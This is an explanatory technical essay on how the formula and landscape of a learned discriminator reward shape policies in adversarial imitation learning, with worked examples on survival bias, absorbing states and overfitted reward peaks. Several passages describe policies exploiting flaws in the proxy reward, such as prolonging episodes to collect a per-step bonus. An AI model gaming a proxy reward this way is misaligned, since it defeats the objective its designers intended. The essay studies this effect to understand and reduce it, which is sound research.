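# How the shape of a learned discriminator reward affects the policy in imitation learning, and how this relates to reward over-optimisation

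## What is a discriminator reward, and what does its shape mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent picks its actions using a rule called the policy, which today is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor so that they count for less.

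A reward is easy to define for chess, where a win earns one point. For driving or walking, designers often start from a loose description of the goal and must turn it into a formula. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a poorly built formula can lead to unpredictable behaviour. Imitation learning replaces the formula with demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from an expert. The expert may be a human operator or another program that already does the task well.

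Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to use such recordings. It uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the current state. When the policy runs on its own, a small mistake takes it to a state slightly outside the recordings, where its predictions are worse. The next mistake therefore tends to be larger, and the errors compound over the episode (one run of the task from start to finish). *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) gives the example of a car that leaves the road. Unless the recordings show a driver steering back onto the road, the cloned policy has no examples of how to recover.

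Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. Compounding errors matter less than when imitating single decisions, because the reward ranks whole trajectories. But many different rewards explain the same demonstrations, as Yu and colleagues note. Many of the search algorithms must also run reinforcement learning repeatedly in an inner loop, which takes a lot of compute.

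### The adversarial loop

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, a method that trains a policy alongside a classifier, the discriminator, instead of trying to recover the expert's own reward. The discriminator takes a state-action pair and outputs a number D between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert. A discriminator reward is any reward computed from D.

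1. **Collect rollouts.** The current policy acts in the environment for some episodes, and the algorithm stores the state-action pairs.
2. **Train the discriminator.** Expert pairs carry the label 1 and the policy's pairs the label 0. Gradient steps on the discriminator's weights raise the average of log D over the expert pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the policy's pairs.
3. **Compute rewards.** A formula turns D into a reward for each of the policy's pairs. Ho and Ermon's formula is −log(1 − D), which grows as D approaches 1.
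4. **Update the policy.** An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm raises the return under these rewards, and the loop goes back to collecting rollouts.

(Readers who go to the original will find the signs swapped. Ho and Ermon's D is the probability that the pair came from the *policy*, and they write a cost, log D, where most later work writes a reward. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, use the expert's probability and flag the difference. All formulas here follow their convention.)

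In Ho and Ermon's version, each round updates the discriminator with a single gradient step. It updates the policy with trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move in one update, because the estimated gradient is noisy. Training needs no further input from the expert once the demonstrations are recorded. It does need a lot of interaction with the environment, about as much as trust region policy optimisation needed to train the experts from the true reward.

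Compounding errors are much less of a problem in this set-up, because the reward covers states the policy itself has reached, including ones that appear in no demonstration, and an action that leads back towards the expert's usual states raises the return. Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, moving a three-dimensional humanoid, cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size they tried. However, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, a simple arm task.

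### What an ideal discriminator outputs

A policy's occupancy measure is how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. When scaled to sum to one, it is a probability distribution over these pairs. Each occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one policy, so a policy with the same occupancy measure as the expert behaves as the expert does.

Now take a single state-action pair and write $\rho_E$ for the expert's share of visits to it and $\rho_\pi$ for the policy's. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, derive the ideal discriminator by treating each pair separately. This pair contributes

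$$\rho_E \log D + \rho_\pi \log(1-D)$$

to the quantity that the discriminator's training raises. The derivative with respect to D is $\rho_E/D - \rho_\pi/(1-D)$, and setting it to zero gives

$$D^* = \frac{\rho_E}{\rho_E + \rho_\pi}.$$

The logit of D is log D − log(1 − D), with natural logarithms. Since $1-D^* = \rho_\pi/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$, the two denominators cancel, and the ideal logit is

$$\log \frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi},$$

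the log of the ratio between the expert's visits and the policy's. Some numbers:

| Pair | Expert's visits | Policy's visits | Ideal D | Ideal logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |

If the expert visits pair A three times as often as the policy does, the logit for A is log 3. If the policy visits pair B four times as often as the expert does, the logit for B is −log 4. A reward that rises with the logit therefore pushes the policy towards A and away from B.

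The ideal logit depends only on the ratio, so a pair with visits of 0.0003 and 0.0001 has the same ideal logit as pair A. In practice, the discriminator can estimate the ratio well for A but not for the rare pair, because a sample of 500 expert pairs would contain about 150 copies of A and most likely none of the rare pair.

Suppose the policy learns its lesson and raises its visits to A from 0.10 to 0.30. The ideal D for A drops from 0.75 to 0.50 and the logit from 1.10 to 0. If the policy overshoots and visits A with a share of 0.60, the logit becomes −0.69 and A now counts against it. Repeated over all pairs, this is how the loop settles. Chirra and colleagues, citing earlier work, state the result: if the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round, the procedure converges to a point where the two occupancy measures are equal. Ho and Ermon describe the same endpoint as a minimum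 of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they coincide, and *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates GAIL in that form. (Their objective also contains an optional bonus for randomness in the policy, which would shift the endpoint a little. Ho and Ermon switched it off on every task except Reacher.)

Once the policy matches the expert, the ideal discriminator $D^*$ equals one half on every state-action pair they visit. Any reward that depends only on D is then flat across these pairs, at 0.69 per step for −log(1 − D) and 0 for the logit. For pairs that neither the expert nor the policy visits, the formula for $D^*$ gives zero divided by zero and the training objective contains no term, so the ideal reward is undefined. A real network still outputs a number for these pairs, but that number depends on how the network happens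 to extrapolate.

The final discriminator of a perfectly successful run therefore contains no description of the task. A new policy trained from scratch on that frozen discriminator would earn the same reward for anything within the expert's range and an arbitrary reward outside it. Blondé and colleagues describe GAIL as learning a measure of similarity between the expert's policy and the agent's, not as trying to recover the reward behind the expert's behaviour. The flat reward also does not correct the finished policy if it drifts. That correction comes only when the discriminator trains on the new rollouts.

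### Three meanings of "shape"

Researchers may use "the shape of a discriminator reward" to mean its formula, its landscape, or how it changes during training. Fixing a problem with one of these does not necessarily affect the others.

The **reward formula** is the function that turns the logit into a reward. Chirra and colleagues separate it from the discriminator, which estimates the ratio of visits. The same discriminator can work with several formulas, and Orsini and colleagues compared four. For pair A, with D at 0.75, the reward is 1.39 under −log(1 − D), 1.10 under the plain logit and −0.29 under log D. Each formula depends only on the logit, so we can plot its curve before training starts, and the curve is the same for every task.

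The **reward landscape** is the reward viewed as a surface over all states and actions, with peaks, slopes and plateaus. The shape of a discriminator's landscape can't be known in advance because it depends on the demonstrations, the policy's rollouts, and the discriminator's architecture and training. Two discriminators may classify their training data equally well but give completely different rewards between the data points, where the policy has to learn from them.

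The usual measure of steepness in a landscape is the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes. Formally, it is the smallest number k for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le k\,|x - x'|$$

holds for every two inputs. Take a robot with one joint, and an expert who always holds it at an angle of 0.50. One possible reward is a broad tent: it equals 1 at 0.50 and falls in a straight line to 0 at a distance of 0.5 on either side. Its slope is 2, and so is its Lipschitz constant. Another possible reward is a narrow spike with the same peak, which falls to 0 within a distance of 0.01. Its constant is 100. Both rewards agree that 0.50 is the best angle. But a policy that holds the joint at 0.30 earns 0.60 under the tent and would earn 0.62 at 0.31, so it can tell which way to move. Under the spike it earns 0 at both angles and learns nothing. A reward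 that jumps from 0 to 1 at some point has no finite constant at all.

This number is a worst case, so a single steep region sets it for the whole function, even if the rest is much flatter. Blondé and colleagues therefore use a local version, which only requires the bound to hold in a neighbourhood of each point in a chosen region. The constant also applies to only one function, so a smooth D does not guarantee a smooth reward. For example, the slope of the logit is the slope of D multiplied by 1/(D(1 − D)), so the logit changes four times as fast as D where D is 0.5, and about a hundred times as fast where D is 0.99.

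The remaining sense of shape is **change during training**. The formula normally stays fixed. Even the one that Chirra and colleagues found by automated search stays the same throughout, and they suggest formulas that adapt to the stage of training as future work. The landscape changes in every round, as it did for pair A when its logit went from 1.10 to 0. Blondé and colleagues call the reward a drifting, non-stationary process, since it is still being learned while the policy trains on it. The drift is harder to control in off-policy methods, which reuse stored data from earlier policies so that they need less interaction with the environment. There the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of past policies, so its logit no longer describes the policy that receives the reward.

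### Why the learned reward is a proxy

Reward over-optimisation means training a policy to increase a learned reward past the point where the true objective stops improving and begins to fall. The learned reward is a proxy, or measurable substitute, for the true objective, and with further training the policy exploits the differences between them.

Most work on reward over-optimisation studies language models, whose reward models learn from human judgements about which of two answers is better. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in the influential *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, define it for static learned models in general, and they name discriminators alongside reward models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, similarly define it as a regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, so a plateau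 in the true reward would not count.

In imitation learning it is less obvious what the "true" objective is. Orsini and colleagues scored their policies by the simulator's built-in reward, which the policies never received in training, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. Chirra and colleagues used a different measure in the search that produced their formula: the Wasserstein distance between the policy's rollouts and the demonstrations, which is roughly the effort needed to move one cloud of points onto the other. A policy could in principle do well on one measure and badly on the other, for instance by solving the task in a way the expert never would, so a claim of over-optimisation in this field is only meaningful if it specifies the measure.

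By either measure, the discriminator reward is a proxy, mainly because there are few demonstrations. The derivation of the ideal discriminator used the expert's full occupancy measure, but the algorithm has only a handful of recordings. Chirra and colleagues, following common practice, took ten demonstrations per task and kept every twentieth step. With control episodes of 1,000 steps, that leaves about 500 points in a continuous space of many dimensions. Ho and Ermon noted this problem from the start. In a large environment, most of the expert's occupancy values estimated from a finite sample are exactly zero, and a policy that matched them exactly could never enter a state the recordings miss.

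Suppose we apply the formula for $D^*$ to such a sample. In a continuous space, the policy's pairs almost never coincide with the expert's. Each recorded expert pair then has a policy share of zero, which gives D = 1, and each of the policy's pairs has an expert share of zero, which gives D = 0. The perfect classifier of the *sample* is thus a set of isolated spikes at the expert's pairs, and it gives every action the policy took the same minimal reward. A discriminator provides useful guidance only if it is imperfect and interpolates between the points. How it interpolates depends on the network and its training, not directly on the expert's intentions. Overfitting moves the discriminator towards the spikes. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is one reason why replaying expert data to the policy helped so little in their experiments, since an overfitted discriminator may give exactly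 those transitions far too high a reward.

More data should narrow the gap. Aouad and colleagues start from the expectation that a proxy built on fewer comparisons is more open to over-optimisation, but their analysis covers preference data, and its rates may not carry over to demonstrations. Even unlimited demonstrations would not close the gap to the task, because the discriminator measures resemblance to the expert, including the expert's habits and accidents.

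In the usual case, which Gao and colleagues studied, the reward model stays fixed while the policy optimises against it. GAIL's discriminator instead trains on the policy's latest behaviour in every round, so a state-action pair that the reward wrongly favours soon appears among the examples labelled 0. The value of D for that pair should then fall, at least if the discriminator's training keeps pace with the policy's.

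## How does the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward change behaviour?

When the discriminator learns that a state-action pair is typical of the policy and not of the expert, its logit x for that pair falls, and so does its output D = sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The reward formula determines how much reward the policy then loses.

GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), equals softplus(x), or log(1 + e^x), where x is the discriminator's logit. It is close to 0 for very negative logits and close to x for very positive ones. Some implementations use log D instead. AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) uses the plain logit. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) introduced FAIRL, a variant of AIRL. Chirra and colleagues found the DAIL formula by automated search.

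| Name | Reward | Divergence | x = −2 | x = 0 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | softplus(x) | Jensen-Shannon | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| log D | −softplus(−x) | one with no common name | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 |
| AIRL | x | reverse KL | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| FAIRL | −x·e^x | forward KL | 0.27 | 0 | −14.8 |
| DAIL | 0.5·sigmoid(x)·(tanh(x) + 1) | none named | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

GAIL's and DAIL's rewards are always positive, log D is always negative, and AIRL's reward takes both signs. FAIRL is the odd one out because its reward doesn't rise steadily with the logit. It peaks at 0.37 where x = −1 and then drops, so a pair that the expert visits about seven times as often as the policy (x = 2) gets the worst reward in the table. (In Ghasemipour and colleagues' own plot, the curve labelled GAIL is log D.)

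### From a divergence to a reward

Most of these formulas come from choosing a divergence between the policy's visit distribution and the expert's. Let u be the ratio ρ_π/ρ_E, which equals e^(−x) for an ideal discriminator, and let f be a convex function with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence is the sum of ρ_E·f(u) over all pairs, and it is zero when the two distributions match.

If the policy raises its visits to one pair by a small amount δ, u for that pair rises by δ/ρ_E and the divergence changes by f′(u)·δ. When the reward for each pair is −f′(u), a small policy update that raises the return therefore lowers the divergence. Chirra and colleagues arrive at the same reward with a longer derivation.

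The reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(ρ_π/ρ_E) over the policy's visits. Here f(u) = u·log u, so f′(u) = 1 + log u, and the reward is x − 1. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the same steps give softplus(x) − 0.69. The usual formulas drop the constants because each policy's visit shares sum to one, so a constant adds the same amount for every policy.

The choice of formula matters most when the policy can't match the expert exactly. Reverse KL penalises the policy heavily for doing things the expert never does, but only lightly for leaving out some of what the expert does. Forward KL averages over the expert's visits instead, so it penalises omissions heavily. Suppose some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. Reverse KL lets the policy settle on one side, while forward KL pushes it to cover both. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019),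 in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, argue that learning one of the demonstrated ways is enough for many tasks. They also argue that GAIL and behavioural cloning often interpolate between the demonstrated ways, which in this example would mean hitting the obstacle.

Ghasemipour and colleagues chose FAIRL's reward, −x·e^x, where x is the discriminator's logit, because its average over the policy's visits equals minus the forward KL divergence. But this equality requires recomputing the reward whenever the policy changes, while a policy update holds the reward fixed. Suppose the expert divides its visits equally between two state-action pairs, while the policy makes 60% of its visits to the first and 40% to the second. The logits are then −0.18 and 0.22, and FAIRL's rewards are 0.15 and −0.28. The policy already visits the first pair too often, and the reward pushes it to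 visit that pair even more.

Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed the odd shape and took it to mean that the policy covers the expert's behaviour from the outside in, first spreading over regions the expert rarely visits and then moving towards the common ones. This fits logits x below −1, where FAIRL's reward rises with x, but between −1 and 0 the reward falls as x rises. The derivation with f′ instead gives a forward KL reward of e^x, which rises everywhere. Ghasemipour and colleagues rejected this reward because its average over the policy's visits is 1 for every policy, but that too holds only if the discriminator has already adapted to the new policy.

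### Survival bias

Dropping the constants is harmless only if all episodes have the same length or end with the same fixed probability at every step, a condition that Ghasemipour and colleagues state in their appendix. Many tasks break this condition. A walking robot's episode ends when it falls, and a robot arm's episode may end when it reaches its target. The return is then roughly the average reward times the number of steps, so a constant is added at every step and the policy can change its total contribution by making episodes longer or shorter.

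If the expert finishes a task in 100 steps, an expert-like episode with x = 0 throughout earns 100 × 0.69 = 69 under GAIL's formula. A policy that wanders for 1,000 steps at x = −2 earns 127, even though the discriminator rates every step as poor. This happens because every step adds a positive reward, so a long, poor episode can earn more than a short, good one, a problem known as survival bias.

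Using log D as the reward creates the opposite bias. A robot that falls after 10 steps, each with x = −2, gets a total reward of −21. One that walks like the expert for 1,000 steps gets −693, so falling early gives the higher return. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias.

These sums ignore discounting, which changes one of the two results. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return under GAIL's formula is 12.7 for wandering and 43.9 for the expert's route, so the formula ranks them correctly. Under log D, falling still has a higher return than walking, at −20 against −69. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a subtler case in which GAIL's formula fails even at this discount.

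Their task has two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and only then to the goal. Half of this policy's moves are from 1 to 2, as are half of the expert's, so the ideal D for that move is 0.5. The final move makes up a quarter of the policy's moves and half of the expert's, which gives D = 2/3. The move back never occurs in the demonstrations and earns about zero. At a discount of 0.99, the detour earns 2.44 and the direct route 1.78. (Kostrikov and colleagues print these rewards with base-10 logarithms, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

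Training the discriminator further doesn't solve this. If the policy almost always takes the direct route, D is close to 0.5 for both of the expert's moves, and a single detour still earns 2.05, compared with 1.38 for the direct route. Perfect imitation is therefore not stable in this task.

A policy can learn from the bonus alone. Kostrikov and colleagues trained one on Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot whose episode ends when it falls, using an untrained discriminator. The discriminator output 0.5 for every state-action pair, so every step earned a reward of 0.69. The policy saw no demonstrations, but it reached about a third of the expert's return and beat behavioural cloning. A good score on Hopper under GAIL's formula is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything useful.

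AIRL's reward is positive for state-action pairs the expert favours and negative for the rest. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* argues that such real-valued rewards avoid both the bias towards prolonging episodes and the bias towards ending them early. Kostrikov and colleagues disagree, because the discriminator easily separates expert data from policy data early in training. Its logits for the policy's data are then nearly all negative, so AIRL's reward encourages the policy to end episodes early, much as log D does.

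Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, trained GAIL policies with eight reward formulas on six simulated tasks, using five demonstrations and five random seeds for each. On Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, where a fall ends the episode, the plain logit and log D both had normalised returns of about 0. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, whose episodes have a fixed length, both worked well, with the plain logit scoring 1.11 and 0.91 and log D scoring 1.10 and 0.89. GAIL's formula scored at least 0.91 on all six tasks. This pattern is what Kostrikov and colleagues' account predicts, and it counts against calling the plain logit, AIRL's reward, unbiased in practice.

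I think GAIL's formula succeeds in Wang's experiments because of the same survival bonus that Kostrikov and colleagues describe, although Wang presents its success as conflicting with their work. Most of his tasks reward staying upright, so the bonus happens to encourage the right behaviour.

### Giving the end of an episode its own reward

Both biases come from an implicit assumption that everything after the end of an episode is worth zero. Zero is worse than continuing if every step earns a positive reward, and better if every step earns a negative one. Kostrikov and colleagues replace this zero with a learned value. When an episode ends, the agent moves to an absorbing state, which it can never leave. The algorithm adds these transitions to both the demonstrations and the policy's data, with an extra input that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere. The discriminator's reward for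 ending an episode then depends on whether the expert does so.

The return from the last step is now that step's reward plus the discounted sum of the absorbing state's learned reward, c, over all later steps. With discount factor γ, that sum is γc/(1 − γ). Kostrikov and colleagues found that using this formula directly was much less stable in practice than letting the reinforcement learning algorithm estimate the value from the added transitions.

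Expert walkers rarely fall, so the absorbing state appears mainly in the policy's data and the discriminator gives it a negative logit, say −2. Under log D with a discount of 0.99, the robot that falls after 10 steps now receives −2.13 per step forever after the fall, a discounted total of −213, while expert-like walking receives −69. For the task with a goal, GAIL's formula gives 69 for finishing like the expert and resting in the absorbing state at a logit of 0, against 12.7 for wandering forever at a logit of −2. Every episode is now infinitely long, so the equal-length condition holds again and adding a constant to the reward no longer affects the ranking.

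Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks, using human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. GAIL's formula without the absorbing state failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations, while their full method learned quickly. Wang points out a practical drawback of the remedy, which is that the environment needs a wrapper that adds the extra states.

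Orsini and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. Five of their ten tasks have episodes of variable length, and in all five, longer episodes tend to mean better behaviour. GAIL's formula did much better than the others on these tasks without absorbing states, but adding absorbing states removed its lead. They conclude that much of the learning had come from the bias more than from imitation.

### Which formula works best?

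Orsini and colleagues trained over 500,000 agents with randomly drawn settings. They averaged each agent's return over training, so that fast learning counted too, and scored each formula by the 95th percentile of these averages. With absorbing states switched on, AIRL's formula was best on every task with synthetic demonstrations (recorded from a trained policy), and log D was only slightly behind. GAIL's formula did worse on Humanoid and on a task in which a robot hand turns a pen.

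GAIL's formula performed better with human demonstrations, which covered two tasks: opening a door and hammering a nail with a five-fingered robot hand. The people decided when they had finished, but the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so matching the demonstrations exactly may have been impossible. Orsini and colleagues suspect that GAIL's formula handles this better because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is bounded. The reward curves fit this explanation. For a state that the expert never visits, the ideal logit goes to minus infinity, and so does AIRL's reward, while GAIL's reward falls only to zero.

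Ke and colleagues' argument predicts that AIRL would do better here, since people often do the same task in several ways and reverse KL lets the policy learn just one of them. The result was the opposite, but two tasks with mismatched episode lengths are a poor test of the argument. Ghasemipour and colleagues could not settle the question either, and they note that a proper test needs experts with several distinct modes of behaviour.

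FAIRL performed so poorly in Orsini and colleagues' first sweep that they left it out of the main experiment. Its performance suffered most with off-policy algorithms. Clipping large rewards helped FAIRL significantly but made little difference with the other formulas, which suggests that FAIRL's exponential term caused the problem. Chirra and colleagues also found that FAIRL performed poorly.

Yet in Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments, FAIRL roughly matched AIRL and sometimes beat it. On Ant with four demonstrations, FAIRL scored 6,607 and AIRL scored 6,024. Tuning probably explains why these results differ from Orsini and colleagues'. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran a separate search over 16 settings for each task and number of demonstrations, and FAIRL needed much weaker gradient penalties and much larger reward scales than AIRL. They also report that AIRL worked over a wider range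 of settings. Orsini and colleagues drew their settings at random, which puts a formula that works only in a narrow range at a disadvantage.

### A formula found by automated search

Chirra and colleagues used a computer search to look for a better formula than the ones derived from divergences. It started from the GAIL, log D, AIRL and FAIRL formulas. In each round, a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, received pairs of formulas with their scores and wrote new ones as short programs. The algorithm trained a policy with each candidate, scored the candidate by the policy's Wasserstein distance from the demonstrations, and kept the best candidates for the next round. The search covered 200 candidates in three hours, all on a simplified version of the Atari game Space Invaders.

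The winner, DAIL, had a 20% lower Wasserstein distance than GAIL on that game and a 12.5% higher normalised return. Part of this gain comes from selecting the best formula on the same game, so the transfer results matter more. On two other simplified Atari games, Asterix and Breakout, DAIL beat all four older formulas on every summary measure. On five simulated control tasks, its mean return was significantly higher than theirs, but its median was slightly below AIRL's. It also beat GAIL on Space Invaders with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and with three of five discriminator regularisation methods. A second search on Space Invaders produced curves of similar shapes, and DAIL ranked among the top five formulas in a search on Breakout.

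DAIL may work because it gives very little reward when the discriminator's logit x is very negative. Since (tanh(x) + 1)/2 equals sigmoid(2x), its formula is sigmoid(x)·sigmoid(2x), which shrinks like e^(3x) for very negative logits, while GAIL's shrinks like e^x. Chirra and colleagues recorded the logits of the pairs that the policy visited in training. Many lay between −1 and 0, and a tail that they identify with near-random behaviour reached about −2. DAIL gives almost no reward in that tail, while GAIL still gives a positive reward, which they argue makes GAIL's signal noisy.

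The paper offers two further pieces of evidence. On HalfCheetah, policies trained with DAIL ended with lower entropy (less randomness in their actions) than those trained with GAIL, close to that of a policy trained on the simulator's true reward. But low entropy may result from successful learning rather than cause it, and a policy can have low entropy and still perform badly. In an ablation on Space Invaders, the full product did best, followed by sigmoid(2x) and then sigmoid(x). At x = −1.8 these three give 0.004, 0.03 and 0.14, so the order fits the explanation. However, the three curves also differ elsewhere, and the search had picked the product for its score on this game.

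Wang's experiment provides an independent check, because his positive formulas differ widely in how much reward they assign to poor behaviour. The second column below shows the reward at x = −2 as a share of the reward at x = 0, and the columns after it show his normalised returns on the four tasks where episodes can end early.

| Reward | Share at x = −2 | Ant | BipedalWalker | Hopper | Walker2d |
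|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(D) | 68% | −0.01 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| √D | 49% | 1.08 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| D | 24% | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| GAIL | 18% | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| D² | 6% | 1.11 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 1.07 |

With exp(D), poor behaviour gets two thirds of the reward that expert-like behaviour gets, and imitation mostly fails. Wang guesses that a reward of at least 1 for unconvincing behaviour damages early learning, which is close to Chirra and colleagues' argument. But returns barely change when poor behaviour gets between 6% and 49% of the expert-like reward, and GAIL's 18% does no visible harm. *Wasserstein Distance guided Adversarial Imitation Learning with Reward Shape Exploration* (2020) likewise found that a positive reward worked on all three of its control tasks and that the formula does not have to be logarithmic. Most of Wang's policies had reached the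 top of the scale, though, so his tasks left little room for a better formula to improve the results.

Over-rewarding near-random behaviour is therefore a problem in extreme cases, but it has not been shown to be the reason DAIL beats GAIL. Survival bias could explain part of the gap. Chirra and colleagues fixed the episode length on the control tasks but not on the Atari games, where DAIL's advantage was clearest. On those games, a small positive reward for poor play can add up over a long episode. Running both formulas with absorbing states on the games would help to separate the two explanations.

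DAIL's formula seems to correspond to a valid f-divergence, although Chirra and colleagues state that it does not and so has no convergence guarantee. In terms of u, the reward is 1/((1 + u)(1 + u²)), which falls as u rises. Its negative therefore rises with u, and any function with a rising derivative is convex, so DAIL's reward equals −f′(u) for some convex f. With an ideal discriminator, episodes of equal length and small policy updates, DAIL lowers the divergence defined by f just as AIRL lowers reverse KL. The same holds for any formula that rises steadily with the logit, which FAIRL's does not. None of these formulas has a guarantee for a discriminator trained on a few hundred expert points.

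## Why do sharp peaks and noise in the reward hamper the policy?

When the discriminator overfits, its reward has narrow peaks at the recorded expert points. Blondé and colleagues argue that these peaks are the main source of trouble in off-policy GAIL. They describe an "overfitting cascade", in which the peaks spread from the discriminator to an estimate of future rewards, and then to the policy.

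### The overfitting cascade

Off-policy methods train another network, the critic, to estimate the value Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In Blondé and colleagues' experiments the policy is deterministic, meaning that it outputs a single action μ(s) for each state. Each update moves the policy's weights θ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mu(s)\;\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)},$$

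averaged over stored states. The second factor is the critic's slope at the policy's current action. The reward affects the policy only through this slope.

If the critic has a narrow peak, its slope guides the policy poorly. Far from the peak, the slope is close to zero, so the policy hardly moves. On the side of the peak, the slope is very steep, so the policy quickly climbs to the top, even if the peak comes only from an accident in one recording. Peaks also disrupt the critic's own training, because a few outlying values produce very large errors.

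GAIL's formula makes the peaks taller because it has no upper limit. The reward rises from 4.6 at D = 0.99 to 6.9 at D = 0.999.

According to Blondé and colleagues, the way off-policy methods estimate values makes the problem worse. The original GAIL used whole rollouts: it added up the discounted rewards that the policy actually collected, which is called Monte Carlo estimation. Off-policy methods use bootstrapping instead. They train the critic towards a target made of one observed reward plus the critic's own estimate for the next step:

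$$r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}).$$

Suppose ordinary steps earn a reward of 0.5 and a single peak earns 5. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a long rollout of ordinary steps has a return of 50, and one that starts on the peak has a return of 54.5, which is only 9% higher. But with one-step bootstrapping and a new critic that still outputs about 0 everywhere, the targets are 0.5 and 5, so the peak looks ten times as good as an ordinary step. If the target includes ten observed rewards before the critic's estimate, the targets are 4.8 and 9.3, so the peak looks about twice as good.

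This difference disappears once the critic is accurate. The one-step target for the peak is then 5 + 49.5 = 54.5, the same as for the whole rollout. The argument therefore applies only while the critic is still learning, but in adversarial imitation that is nearly always the case because the reward keeps changing. Bootstrapping also reuses the critic's mistakes. If the critic wrongly extends a peak to neighbouring state-action pairs, the targets for earlier states include that mistake, reduced by only 1% per step. Monte Carlo estimates avoid this because they contain only rewards the policy collected.

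Blondé and colleagues used ten-step targets for this reason. Even so, their off-policy learner failed without a smoothness penalty on the discriminator, while on-policy GAIL could reach its best performance without one. This difference fits their account, but it doesn't isolate the effect of bootstrapping, because the off-policy learner also reuses old data.

Their experiments also smoothed the critic directly by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2, to the next action when computing a target. On average, the target then uses the critic's mean value over neighbouring actions. This averaging would shrink a peak that falls to zero within 0.01 on either side to about 2% of its height. But the noise changes only the action, so it doesn't smooth peaks that depend on the state. Even with this noise, the off-policy learner failed without the smoothness penalty.

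### How reward errors accumulate

The reward can be wrong even where it has no sharp peak. The discriminator may be unable to represent the ideal function exactly, and it learns from a finite sample. Blondé and colleagues extend a standard analysis of critic errors to include this reward error. Let r be the ideal reward, e the error in the learned reward and c the critic's own error, where both errors can be positive or negative. The critic's estimate then satisfies

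$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r_t + e_t + c_t + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

Replacing the Q on the right with the same expression for the next step, over and over, gives

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i\,(r_{t+i}+e_{t+i}+c_{t+i})\Big].$$

The current value therefore contains the reward errors of all future steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward error of 0.01 per step changes the value by 1. The effect of random errors depends on how strongly they are correlated. If each step's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the value's error has a standard deviation of 0.71 when the errors are independent and 10 when every step in a rollout has the same error. Neighbouring states are similar inputs to a neural network, so its errors on them probably don't cancel as well as independent errors would.

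Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 reduces these two figures to 0.23 and 1, but rewards more than about 22 steps ahead then count for less than a tenth of their full weight.

The policy also turns random errors in the value estimates into systematic overestimation. It moves towards the actions with the highest estimated values, and some of those estimates are high only because of error. Errors in the learned reward make the overestimation worse. This resembles reward over-optimisation, since the policy exploits errors in an estimate. Blondé and colleagues counter it by training two critics and using the lower of their estimates in the target, which is a standard technique.

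### Why a changing reward makes this worse

The critic's bootstrapped targets move during training because they contain its own output. A discriminator that is still learning also moves them, because it changes the reward. A fixed reward, even one with errors, would give the critic a fixed function to learn. Blondé and colleagues recompute the reward of each stored transition with the latest discriminator, so their targets contain no outdated rewards, but the critic's existing estimates still reflect the earlier ones.

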